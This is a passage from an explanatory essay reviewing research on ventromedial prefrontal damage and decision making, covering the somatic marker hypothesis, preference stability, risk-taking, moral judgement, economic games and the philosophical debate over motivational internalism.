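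Results from frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, are less consistent. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of the variant that mainly changes behaviour. In one study, patients with mild disease preferred the bad decks. In another, some patients scored normally on standard tests and others didn't, but both groups did worse than healthy people in the last part of the game. One man's only abnormal result was on the Iowa game, a year before his other abilities declined.

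But another study in the review found that patients with good general scores played about as well as healthy people, partly because the healthy people varied so much. In that study, poor play was associated with shrinkage in the prefrontal cortex, but also in the visual cortex at the back of the brain and in the cerebellum. The disease affects too much of the brain for these patients' results to show much about the vmPFC in particular.

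The same review describes a task in which players pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns money, which they lose if the balloon bursts. Patients with this dementia stopped pumping early and did not improve with practice. Since they were cautious here, a general taste for risk can't explain their poor results. A failure to learn from experience would fit both games better.

### Playing without signals from the body

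Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2005), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, reviewed the dispute. They call the theory elegant and find reasonable evidence for the brain network that Damasio proposed, but they conclude that the Iowa game no longer provides strong support for it, because players can understand the payoffs, the sweat responses can be interpreted in several ways, and healthy players vary widely. Poor working memory, poor reversal learning, risk-taking, apathy or insensitivity to results could each produce a low score. The Iowa team had already replied to the points about conscious knowledge and reversal learning in the exchange with Maia and McClelland.

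Dunn and colleagues also object that hardly any experiments had shown that signals from the body *cause* good play. A correlation between sweating and good choices can't establish this. A better test is to see how people play when their vmPFC is intact but their brains receive less information from the body.

North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the game to people with complete tetraplegia from an injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck, which blocks the signals that travel to the brain through the spinal cord from below that level. The patients took no more cards from the bad decks than matched healthy people did, and they finished with about as much money. If good decisions depended on those signals, the patients should have taken more cards from the bad decks.

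North and O'Carroll do not treat this as a refutation. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones reach the brain in the blood. They suggest these routes may matter at least as much as the spinal cord.

People with pure autonomic failure have a different loss, because their bodies produce much less feedback. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* reports that they played the Iowa game as well as healthy people. The nerves that fail in this disease include those that control sweating. A person can evidently lose the bodily reactions that skin conductance measures and still avoid the bad decks, so the lack of warning sweat in people with vmPFC damage cannot be why they play badly.

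Neither group lost every signal from the body. The people with tetraplegia kept the vagus nerve, and those with autonomic failure could still sense their muscles. Both experiments also found no difference, which is weak evidence when groups are small, as they usually are with rare conditions. But together the experiments make it unlikely that people need new signals from the body each time they choose.

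Damasio's answer to results like these is the as-if loop, in which the brain simulates a bodily state, such as a tight stomach, without needing the body to produce it. He already thought in 1996, before these results, that this loop had largely replaced the body loop and that people perhaps used it more often. It also explains why the two kinds of patient differ. Someone with autonomic failure or a spinal injury still has a vmPFC that can start the simulation, while someone with vmPFC damage has lost the starting point of both loops. The researchers who tested the people with autonomic failure favour an explanation of this kind. Since the disease begins in middle age, the patients had decades to learn which situations go with which bodily states before they lost them.

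North and O'Carroll cite one contrary result, a 1998 conference abstract in which Bechara, Tranel and colleagues reported that people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, took too many cards from the bad decks. If this is right, signals from the body do matter. But the theory must then explain why simulation through the as-if loop protects people with autonomic failure or a spinal injury but not people with neuropathy.

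The as-if loop saves the theory but makes it harder to test. Without the loop, the theory makes a bold claim about the body that experimenters can test by recording sweat or finding people with damaged nerves. Once the loop is added, normal play in such people no longer counts against the theory, and missing sweat no longer explains anything. The remaining claim is that the brain stores how past outcomes affected us and uses this to value the options in front of us. That may well be true. It is close to a view that Schneider and Koenigs draw from Fellows and Farah's work, which doesn't involve the body and holds that people with vmPFC damage fail because they can't work out accurately what things are worth.

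Emotion could still matter to decisions if the somatic marker hypothesis were false. In their review *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, the philosophers Linquist and Bartol observe that research on vmPFC damage suggests a key role for emotions in practical decisions, and describe Damasio's hypothesis as a "putative account of the mechanism". The mechanism also makes a prediction that measurements of sweating can't test. Both loops end in the insula and the neighbouring cortex that represents the body, so damage there should impair people's choices even when the vmPFC is intact.

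## Preferences, risk and money

Fellows and Farah's research suggests that people with vmPFC damage can't accurately work out what things are worth. If so, they should have trouble even with choices that, unlike the Iowa Gambling Task, involve no learning and no penalties, such as choosing between an apple and a pear. Simple choices also show whether the patients still want things. Someone without any emotion might have no preferences at all, while someone with faulty emotion should still like some things more than others, though perhaps less consistently.

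### Choices that go round in circles

Economists expect a rational person's preferences to be *transitive*. A man who prefers apples to pears, and pears to plums, should also prefer apples to plums. If he prefers plums to apples, his preferences form a cycle, and a trader could exploit him. Starting with a plum, he would pay ten cents to swap it for a pear, ten more to swap the pear for an apple, and another ten to swap the apple for a plum, leaving him with the fruit he started with and thirty cents less.

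In 2007, Fellows and Farah showed people pairs of foods, colours or famous people and asked which they preferred. People with vmPFC damage made more cyclical choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) found a similar fault in choices between real snacks in varying amounts. People with vmPFC damage broke the generalised axiom of revealed preference more often than other people. Choices satisfy this axiom if, and only if, they could come from someone who always picks what they value most. For example, a shopper who buys basket X when basket Y is cheaper should not buy Y on another day when X is cheaper.

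Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the 2007 experiment with harder choices. They tested 15 people with vmPFC damage, eight with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. Each person saw 12 items in each of five categories (fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies) and chose between every possible pair within each category. The vmPFC group's choices were again the most erratic. The groups did not differ significantly when they judged which of two lines was longer or which of two men looked older, so the patients did not have trouble comparing pictures in general.

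### Noisy preferences and missing preferences

Henri-Bhargava and colleagues considered that the patients might have made cyclical choices because they were indifferent, chose too hastily, or valued the same thing differently from one moment to the next. Decision times helped distinguish these explanations. Healthy people choose quickly when they like one option much more than the other and slowly when they like both about equally. The patients did the same, at about the same speed. Indifferent people would find no choice easier than another, so their speed should not vary in this way, and hasty people should be faster overall. The researchers therefore favour the explanation that the patients' values were unstable.

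It is also surprising that people with this kind of damage chose between two puppies at normal speed, since EVR could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, point out that counting cycles can't tell an unstable preference from a truly cyclical one. Someone who slightly prefers apples to plums will sometimes pick the plum, and one such pick can complete a cycle. The way to find out is to ask the same question many times. If a person always chooses from some transitive ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, then for any three options the chances of choosing one over another must satisfy:

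P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Here are four invented choosers:

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | 95% | 98% | 0.92 | Yes |
| Noisy | 65% | 65% | 70% | 0.60 | Yes |
| Cyclical | 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.70 | No |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | Yes |

Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with vmPFC damage, ten with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. In each of three categories (artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles), participants saw all ten possible pairs of five items, 15 times each, and chose one item each time. None of the vmPFC patients significantly broke the rule in any category. Healthy people broke it in five of their 60 tests, nearly all of them with gambles.

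The patients' preferences were still less stable. In a separate set of choices, each offered only once, 9.9% of their choices were cyclical, against 5.7% for healthy people. Yu and colleagues also fitted a model that treats a decision as a running tally, which drifts towards the preferred option but also fluctuates at random. The fluctuations were larger in the vmPFC patients than in either other group, but the drift was not significantly weaker.

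Passing the test does not rule out indifference, because someone who tosses a coin every time also passes. The patients' individual choices are better evidence. One patient, who had made unusually many cyclical choices, picked each of the other four artworks over their least favourite at least 93% of the time, which shows a firm dislike. Another patient picked the preferred artwork in each pair only 53% to 73% of the time, and the low end of that range is close to having no preference. But Yu and colleagues had deliberately picked items that people like about equally, so some wavering is normal.

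It is less clear that the instability is specific to the vmPFC. In Yu's experiment, people with other frontal damage made almost as many cyclical choices (9.1%), which the earlier experiments had not found. Preferences can also become unstable without brain damage. According to *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, mental tiredness makes healthy people's attitudes to risk more variable, so unstable preferences do not by themselves show that someone has lost their emotions.

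The patients in these experiments still preferred some things to others, though the order of their preferences shifted. *Economic and social values in the brain* describes any inconsistencies as small and notes that the patients still decide readily. Yu and colleagues infer that several brain regions, probably including the striatum and the hippocampus (a structure important for memory), compute the value of things, so the others can partly compensate when the vmPFC is damaged.

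### Cola and a full stomach

Many people who prefer Pepsi in a blind tasting favour Coke when they can see the brand. In *Prefrontal cortex damage abolishes brand-cued changes in cola preference*, Koenigs and Tranel tested this "Pepsi paradox" in people with vmPFC damage. Both the patients and the comparison groups preferred Pepsi when tasting blind. When the researchers added brand information, the comparison groups' preference changed, but the patients still preferred Pepsi.

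The patients therefore had a stable liking for a taste, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of pleasure. Koenigs and Tranel, quoted in Natural Rationality's *Coke, Pepsi, and The Brain* (2008), suggest that the patients lacked "normal affective processing" and so relied mainly on taste. That is plausible, but vmPFC damage also impairs memory, and a brand can sway only people who recall its associations. People could also disagree about whether being unaffected by a brand is a deficit or an improvement.

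Reber and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions*, used a method from animal research to test whether patients adjust their choices when they stop wanting something. Participants learned which actions produced which foods, then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. A person who chooses actions for their results should then avoid the action that produces that food, but the patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing it.

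The patients had learned which action led to which food as well as anyone, and they apparently felt the same about the food as other people did, since they rated its pleasantness normally. But neither the knowledge nor the feeling changed their choices. Elliot's failure was different, because Damasio described him as knowing without feeling. If this result is typical, some patients choose badly because their feelings, though normal, no longer influence what they do.

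### Risk and waiting

Damasio's theory predicts that people without somatic markers will take more risks and be less patient. In *Experimental Tests of the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, Leland and Grafman (2003) asked 17 men with vmPFC damage and 27 healthy people hypothetical questions about money, with all the odds stated. Twelve of the 17 patients accepted an even chance of winning or losing $750, as did 17 of the 26 healthy people who answered. Across nine such choices, the patients were no more willing to take risks than the healthy group.

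The researchers also asked how much money at a later date would be worth the same as a smaller amount today. In place of $100 today, the typical (median) patient wanted $500 in a year and the typical healthy person wanted $200. A higher figure means less willingness to wait, but answers varied enormously within both groups, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups were equally willing to wait. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* reports a later experiment in which 12 people with vmPFC damage gave up more money than 41 healthy people to avoid waiting. Both groups became more patient when the researchers prompted them to imagine events in their own lives at the time the money would arrive. The patients could use a thought about the future once someone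 else had supplied it, much as LG could find his way to work when someone kept reminding him where he was going.

Leland and Grafman asked one question twice in the same words. Eight of the 17 patients gave the same answer both times, compared with 18 of 26 healthy people. Research on unstable preferences would predict a difference in this direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

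### The investment game

Damasio tells of a patient with vmPFC damage who drove to the laboratory on an icy road. Other drivers reached a patch of ice, panicked, braked and skidded. The patient remembered not to brake, steered gently out of a skid and drove on. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites this story as a reason to think that less emotion might sometimes lead to better decisions. Damasio and Bechara, from the team behind the somatic marker hypothesis, were among the researchers on the paper's experiment.

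Each player began with $20, which they would receive as a gift certificate, less any losses and plus any winnings. In each of 20 rounds they chose whether to keep a dollar or invest it. If they invested, the experimenter tossed a coin. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. The average return on an invested dollar is therefore:

(0.5 × $0) + (0.5 × $2.50) = $1.25

A player who keeps the dollar every time ends with $20. Investing every time should produce $25 on average, with only about a 13% chance of ending with less than $20. Most people are still reluctant to take small, favourable gambles like these one at a time.

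The researchers tested 15 people with damage to areas involved in emotion. Only eight had damage to the orbital cortex, on both sides. Four had damage to the right insula or nearby cortex that represents the body, and three had damage to both amygdalas. The seven comparison patients had dorsolateral damage.

| | Damage to emotion areas | Healthy people | Comparison patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
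| Rounds invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Rounds invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested often at the start. The healthy people and comparison patients then became more cautious, especially after a loss, while the patients with damage to emotion areas carried on much as before. Each coin toss is independent, so a player should ignore the last one, and these patients came close to doing so. After a round in which they had kept the dollar, they invested in the next one about 74% of the time, so they were not just repeating their previous choice.

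The patients' advantage was smaller than their earnings suggest. Each investment adds 25 cents on average, so a group that invests in 83.7% of rounds should finish with about $24.19, and one that invests in 60.7% should finish with about $23.04. Better choices therefore account for only a little over a dollar of the $5.63 gap between the two patient groups. The rest is luck with the coin, so the share of rounds invested is the more important result.

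It's also uncertain whether weaker emotion produced the good choices. Shiv and colleagues inferred it from where the damage was and from earlier tests, and did not measure what anyone felt during the game. People with vmPFC damage reacted strongly to losses in the regret experiment, so they may well feel a loss without letting it affect their next choice. The 15 patients the researchers chose had all done badly at the Iowa game before, and the seven comparison patients had all done well, so the groups differed in how they gamble as well as in where their brains were damaged. The eight with orbital damage invested in 79% of rounds, the lowest share of the three lesion groups, so the game is weaker evidence about the vmPFC than popular retellings suggest.

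One retelling of the experiment, from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), reported Bechara's theory that successful stock market investors might be "functional psychopaths", who control their emotions better than other people or feel them less intensely. The experiment included no investors, and its data from 15 patients with brain damage is weak evidence about people who pick shares for a living.

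### Giving up on a failing goal

Healthy people often stick with a project for too long once they have put time or money into it. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) measured this with a fishing game in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. Players earned a reward each time they filled a net with octopus, crab or fish. On every turn, bars showed how much of each was on offer, and the player chose one kind. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched had to empty it and start again. The amounts usually changed slowly, but occasionally one dropped or rose sharply, and abandoning a half-full net could then be the better choice.

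The researchers compared the players with a computer model that simulated how the amounts might change and picked the option likely to fill the net soonest. Healthy players switched less readily than the model, and this reluctance grew as their net filled.

Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 23 people with brain damage in various places. Damage to one region, in the vmPFC, predicted less of this stubbornness. The five patients with damage there filled their nets faster than patients with damage elsewhere, by about three-quarters of a turn per net. They were also slightly faster than healthy people of the same age, but that difference was not statistically significant.

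The researchers found the five patients by searching for brain damage that went with low stubbornness, and this method exaggerates how unusual they were. But brain scans of healthy players had independently identified almost the same area, and four of the five had damage there. The patients' choices were no more random than other players', unlike those of the patients with unstable tastes. Holton and colleagues think the vmPFC normally keeps attention on the current goal, so people with damage there continue to notice the alternatives.

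*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar improvement in betting. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, then decided how much to bet on it. In healthy people, each bet influenced the next. This bias was weaker in 17 people with damage to the inner prefrontal cortex on one side, and in one patient with vmPFC damage on both sides, which is rare.

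### Why the same change helps and harms

In the investment game and the betting task, irrelevant information, such as the last coin toss or the size of the last bet, normally influences people's choices. Patients who were less influenced by it did better. In the Iowa game, by contrast, past results are the only guide to the decks, and a player who makes poor use of them loses. Shiv and colleagues also note that their players knew the odds, while players of the Iowa game do not.

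The icy road was also a situation with one right response, which the driver already knew, so he only had to avoid panicking. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, until Damasio told him to come on the second date, and he agreed at once. There was no rule for choosing between them. A slight preference for either would have been enough, and most people would have found one in seconds.

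These patients may do worse when they have to work out what each option is worth, by remembering past results or noticing that they are full, than when they are shown it, as they were by the bars on the screen in the fishing game. This fits most of the experiments, but not the regret experiment, in which the gambles were in plain view and people with vmPFC damage still chose the better one only about half the time.

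Dropping goals easily is useful in a laboratory task where a net takes about seven turns to fill. Holton and colleagues caution that outside the laboratory, concentrating on one goal and ignoring the rest is probably an advantage. Elliot's flexibility did not serve him well, because he abandoned his work for whatever interested him more.

Even a small instability could do great damage over time. Suppose the woman with the missed mortgage payments decides to sell her car, and reconsiders every morning for the ten days it takes to find a buyer. If she has a 95% chance of favouring the sale each morning, independently of the day before, she has about a 60% chance of getting through all ten days without changing her mind. If the daily chance is 80%, that falls to about 11%. Real decisions aren't independent from day to day, and no one has measured these chances in patients. But the example shows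 how someone could choose sensibly between chocolate bars, with a few more slips than usual, and still often fail to finish things that take several days.

The laboratory results are good evidence that people with vmPFC damage have likes and dislikes and can choose well when the odds are clear, but poor evidence of how they would handle their savings. The experimenters supplied all the options, most of the stakes were trivial or imaginary, and a bad choice had no consequences after the session ended. In Discover's *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?*, Loewenstein said that people are rewarded for taking risks in the stock market, but in other situations they can lose their jobs and families by doing so. A coin toss can't show whether someone will trust the wrong person or ignore a friend's advice, as Elliot did.

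## Moral judgement and treatment of other people

Gage showed his workmates little respect after his injury, and patient A made cruel remarks about his wife. Researchers have since studied how people with vmPFC damage judge and treat others, using moral dilemmas and games in which one player's choices affect another's money. The patients seem cold in some of these experiments and angry in others, which is hard to explain as a simple loss of emotion.

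### Harming one person to save several

A runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In one version, you can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but most people are much more reluctant to push. A common explanation is that the thought of pushing someone to their death is so upsetting that it outweighs the benefit of saving more lives. If so, people with weaker emotional reactions should be more willing to push, but no more willing than anyone else to turn the car.

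Two teams tested this in 2007. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to six people with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Each scenario ended with a question about whether the participant would do something to bring about some result.

| Kind of scenario | Number | Example | Answers of people with vmPFC damage |
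|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | Taking a train instead of a bus to arrive on time | Normal |
| Impersonal | 11 | Turning the railway car towards one person and away from five | Normal |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | Abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | Normal: they always refused |
| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | They approved more often |

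The researchers classed a personal scenario as low-conflict if all, or all but one, of the comparison participants gave the same answer. In the high-conflict scenarios, the odds that a vmPFC patient would approve were 4.7 times those for a healthy person and 5.4 times those for a patient with damage elsewhere. For example, if a healthy person had a 30% chance of approving, odds 4.7 times as high would give the patient a 67% chance. The vmPFC patients approved more often than both comparison groups in all 13 high-conflict scenarios.

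The patients made more utilitarian choices, meaning choices that aim at the greatest total welfare. But they were not indifferent to killing or cruelty, since they rejected every low-conflict act, and healthy people had rated those acts as no less emotional than the high-conflict ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, and follow whichever rule applies when only one does. When the rules conflict, most people's feelings weigh heavily against the harm, but the patients' feelings have less influence.

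All six patients had weak skin conductance responses to emotional pictures. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypothesis rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and judged most of the patients severely impaired. Their general mood was normal. The paper nevertheless attributes their answers to "the absence of an emotional reaction" to harming others, although the researchers did not measure anyone's emotional reaction to the dilemmas.

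Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found much the same in seven patients and 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to accept personal violations and decided more quickly, but answered the impersonal and non-moral questions normally.

In *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) recorded skin conductance, a measure of sweating, while people considered moral dilemmas. Patients with vmPFC damage again approved of personal violations more often, and they had no skin conductance responses before doing so. Among healthy people, those with stronger responses before answering gave fewer utilitarian answers.

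This is the most direct evidence that emotion influences the answers. But the lesion may have caused the two changes separately, as with the sweat recordings from the Iowa Gambling Task. The link in healthy people can't be a side effect of a lesion, but it doesn't show whether the emotion or the judgement came first. Someone who has already decided that an act is terrible may sweat because of that decision.

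Difficulty picturing the baby probably doesn't explain on its own why the patients were more willing to approve of smothering it. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports on people with damage to both hippocampi, who also have trouble imagining detailed scenes. They approved of the utilitarian option less often than healthy people, and their skin responses showed more arousal.

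### Judging failed attempts to harm

Moral judgement also depends on what people intend. Suppose a woman stirs white powder into a friend's coffee. She may believe it is sugar or poison, and it may be either. Depending on the combination, the result is a harmless act, an accident, an attempted murder or a murder. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, gave people 24 stories, six of each kind, and asked them to rate what the person did from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

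Nine people with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain judged failed attempts to harm someone more permissible than did seven people with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. The three groups gave similar ratings to harmless acts, accidents and successful attempts. All nine people with vmPFC damage also judged a failed attempt more permissible than an accident that hurt someone. The comparison groups tended to judge the accident more permissible, but that difference was not statistically significant.

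The patients still rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts, so they had noticed the bad intentions. They also excused accidents as readily as other people did, which requires understanding that someone acted on a false belief. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that the patients understood the intentions but reacted to them with too little emotion. This fits Bechara and Damasio's proposal that vmPFC damage weakens emotional reactions to imagined events more than to present ones, since the story states that a friend was poisoned but a reader has to infer the intention.

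The proposal is plausible, but Young and colleagues did not measure emotion during the task. It's also uncertain whether patients judge accidents normally, because *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* cites evidence that they judge both accidental and attempted harm abnormally.

A simpler explanation is that the patients give too much weight to outcomes. This would explain the findings of both experiments, since saving five people is a better outcome than saving one, and a failed poisoning hurts nobody. Five of the nine patients had also taken part in the 2007 experiment by Koenigs and colleagues, so the two findings come partly from the same people.

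### Refusing unfair offers

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept even one dollar, but people refuse about half of offers below 30% of the total, often because they are angry at the unfairness.

Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, had people with vmPFC damage respond to 22 proposers, each of whom offered a share of $10. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did.

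Patients with vmPFC damage accepted fewer of these offers than other people did. If the damage simply removed emotion, they should have accepted more, because they would have had no anger to weigh against the money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts their lower acceptance rate with their utilitarian answers to the dilemmas and concludes that a simple explanation in terms of altered emotional responsiveness "does not seem viable".

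Koenigs and colleagues think the two results reflect different emotional problems. The dilemmas describe imaginary harm to other people and call on compassion and guilt, which are weak in these patients. An unfair offer is a real slight to the patient, and provokes frustration that the patient controls poorly. This fits relatives' descriptions of patients as both unfeeling and irritable. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Response to Greene*, also reject the idea that the patients' emotions are blunted in general, and suggest that they have selectively lost the feelings that motivate people to help others.

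Players of the Ultimatum Game also gained or lost real money, while the moral dilemmas asked about hypothetical acts, such as smothering a baby. We don't know what patients would do if they faced these dilemmas in real life.

### Cash in an envelope

Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, questioned whether anger caused the refusals. A person might refuse €2 because she is furious, or because the promise of €2 later means little to her. They tested seven people with vmPFC damage, six with damage outside the frontal lobes and 14 healthy people on three versions of the game. In the standard version, the offer appeared on a screen and players received their winnings later. In another, the proposer also handed over an envelope of cash, which the player could keep if she accepted. In the third, a computer generated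 the offers at random.

In the standard version, the vmPFC patients again refused more unfair offers than the other groups. With the cash in front of them, they accepted about as many as everyone else. Having the cash there raised a patient's estimated chance of accepting an unfair offer by 54 percentage points but made no significant difference to healthy people.

The offers were equally unfair with or without the envelope, so anger can't easily explain the change. The patients also reported no more anger than other people did. Healthy people sweated more at unfair offers than at fair ones, but the five patients whose sweating the researchers recorded did not. All three groups said that unfair offers made them less angry when they came from a computer than when they came from a person. Healthy people accepted more of the computer's offers than of a person's, but the patients refused both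 equally often.

Moretti and colleagues conclude that vmPFC damage reduces the value that people place on abstract or delayed money. Their experiment is good evidence that anger was not the main reason for the refusals, though the ratings might have missed brief anger because players gave them only after each session. We also can't tell from the experiment whether seeing the money or getting it immediately made the difference. Whether Koenigs or Moretti is right, the patients were not emotionless, because even in Moretti's experiment they reported as much anger as anyone else.

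### Sharing and trust

Economists have a formula that shows how someone could be both stingy and quick to refuse a bad deal:

value = own money − *envy* × (how far the other person is ahead) − *guilt* × (how far I am ahead)

Suppose a player can divide $10 however she likes. An equal split is worth 5 to her, and keeping everything is worth 10 − (10 × *guilt*), so she will keep everything if her *guilt* is below 0.5. If someone else offers her $1 and keeps $9, accepting is worth 1 − (8 × *envy*) and refusing is worth 0, so she will refuse if her *envy* is above 0.125. A player with low *guilt* and ordinary *envy* would therefore give little away and still reject a small share.

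In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009) studied six people with vmPFC damage who played a sharing game, the Ultimatum Game and a trust game. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the sum grows on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. The patients gave away less than healthy people and returned less of the money entrusted to them, though their expectations of how others would behave were normal. The researchers fitted a model with terms for guilt and envy to these choices and concluded that the patients had a "specific insensitivity to guilt".

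In the model, *guilt* is a number estimated from choices, so a low value does not show that someone feels no guilt. A person might keep the money because she values it highly. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) raise this problem with economic games, where giving to someone else leaves less for oneself, in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. They avoided it by asking people to exert effort instead of giving up money.

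### Working and learning for someone else

Lockwood and colleagues tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each round, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their full strength and earn between two and ten. The credits were exchanged for money, which went to the participant on half the rounds and, on the other half, to someone they had briefly met without learning who it was.

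The people with vmPFC damage earned about as much for themselves as the other groups did, but for the other person they earned 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than patients with damage elsewhere. They chose to work for the other person less often, and when they did, they sometimes failed to squeeze hard enough. They succeeded on 87% of the rounds in which they worked for the other person, compared with 95% of those in which they worked for themselves. Healthy people succeeded on about 97% of both.

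A general loss of drive can't explain this, because the patients worked normally for their own reward. They also worked for the other person, though less than the other groups did. People in every group favoured themselves, but the vmPFC patients did so more strongly.

Willingness to help varied with the exact location of the damage. Damage to the inner wall of the vmPFC was associated with less willingness to help. Within the vmPFC group, people with damage further to the side were more willing to work for someone else than the other patients were. An average for "vmPFC patients" can therefore hide opposite changes, as it did in the studies of what patients feel.

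Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, tested learning in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. They played for themselves, for an anonymous person, or for points that benefited no one. The study included 28 people with vmPFC damage, many of whom may also have been Lockwood's patients. When playing for the other person, they chose the better symbol only 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. They did better than chance when playing for themselves or for no one, and the comparison groups did so in all three conditions.

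Indifference to the other person doesn't fully explain this result. A player who didn't care about them should learn equally well whether that person or nobody benefits, but the patients learned worse when the other person benefited. They also reported as much empathy as the other groups. They may have had poor insight into their own empathy, or felt normal concern that did not help them learn.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, players overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy before dividing money with partners in the Ultimatum Game. Scheffer and colleagues report that comparison participants gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but people with vmPFC damage did not.

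In Scheffer's own 2026 experiment on child refugees, by contrast, people with vmPFC damage did not avoid concentrating on the children's feelings. Healthy people reported that this took more effort than describing the children's appearance, while the vmPFC patients reported no significant difference. Attending to a child's feelings in that task cost no money and required no action, so patients may be willing to consider other people's feelings but less willing to act on them. This is a guess, because the studies used different patients and the 2026 one was small.

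### Can people judge without being moved?

Suppose the woman with the missed mortgage payments says she ought to repay her brother but has no inclination at all to do it. Some philosophers would deny that she really thinks she ought to. Their view, *motivational internalism*, is that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least slightly motivated to do it, though other motives may outweigh this one.

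The view matters because many philosophers also hold that a belief about facts can't motivate anyone without a desire. If both claims are true, a moral judgement must be more than a belief about facts.

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003) that people with vmPFC damage are counterexamples to internalism, the view that making a moral judgement necessarily involves some motivation to act on it. Unlike people injured in early childhood, they learned moral concepts normally before their injuries, and they can still apply them. Elliot, for example, did well on a test of moral reasoning. Yet such patients often fail to act on what they say, and they lack normal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies took this as evidence that they make moral judgements without the usual motivation. Internalists can answer that moral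 judgements motivate only people who are rational or psychologically normal, but she thought this made their claim too weak to be interesting.

Another internalist reply is that a patient who says "stealing is wrong" means only that other people call it wrong. Roskies found no reason to think brain injury had changed what the patients meant by their words.

Michael Cholbi, in *Belief Attribution and the Falsification of Motive Internalism* (2006), doubted that the patients have the moral beliefs they express. He argued that we infer people's beliefs from their actions as well as their words, so a mismatch is a reason to doubt the words. Roskies replied that we can't make sense of the patients' behaviour without crediting them with moral beliefs, and that Cholbi had given no good reason to distrust their reports.

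Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine made a different objection in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008). They argued that internalism concerns a person's judgement about what she herself ought to do in the situation she is in. Someone can say whether a stranger should steal a drug for his wife without making that kind of judgement.

Elliot's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do supports Kennett and Fine's argument. He may have known what people in general ought to do without judging what he himself ought to do. In that case his inaction isn't evidence against internalism, because he had made no judgement that could have motivated him.

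The later experiments found some abnormal moral judgements, but they weaken Roskies's case mainly by casting doubt on whether the patients lacked moral motivation entirely. The patients still judged most cases as other people did, and one sincere judgement with no motivation at all would refute internalism. However, weak sweating at pictures doesn't show that motivation was absent, and neither does failing to act, since other motives may have been stronger. When Lockwood and colleagues measured motivation directly, people with vmPFC damage worked less for a stranger but still worked, and reduced motivation is compatible with internalism.

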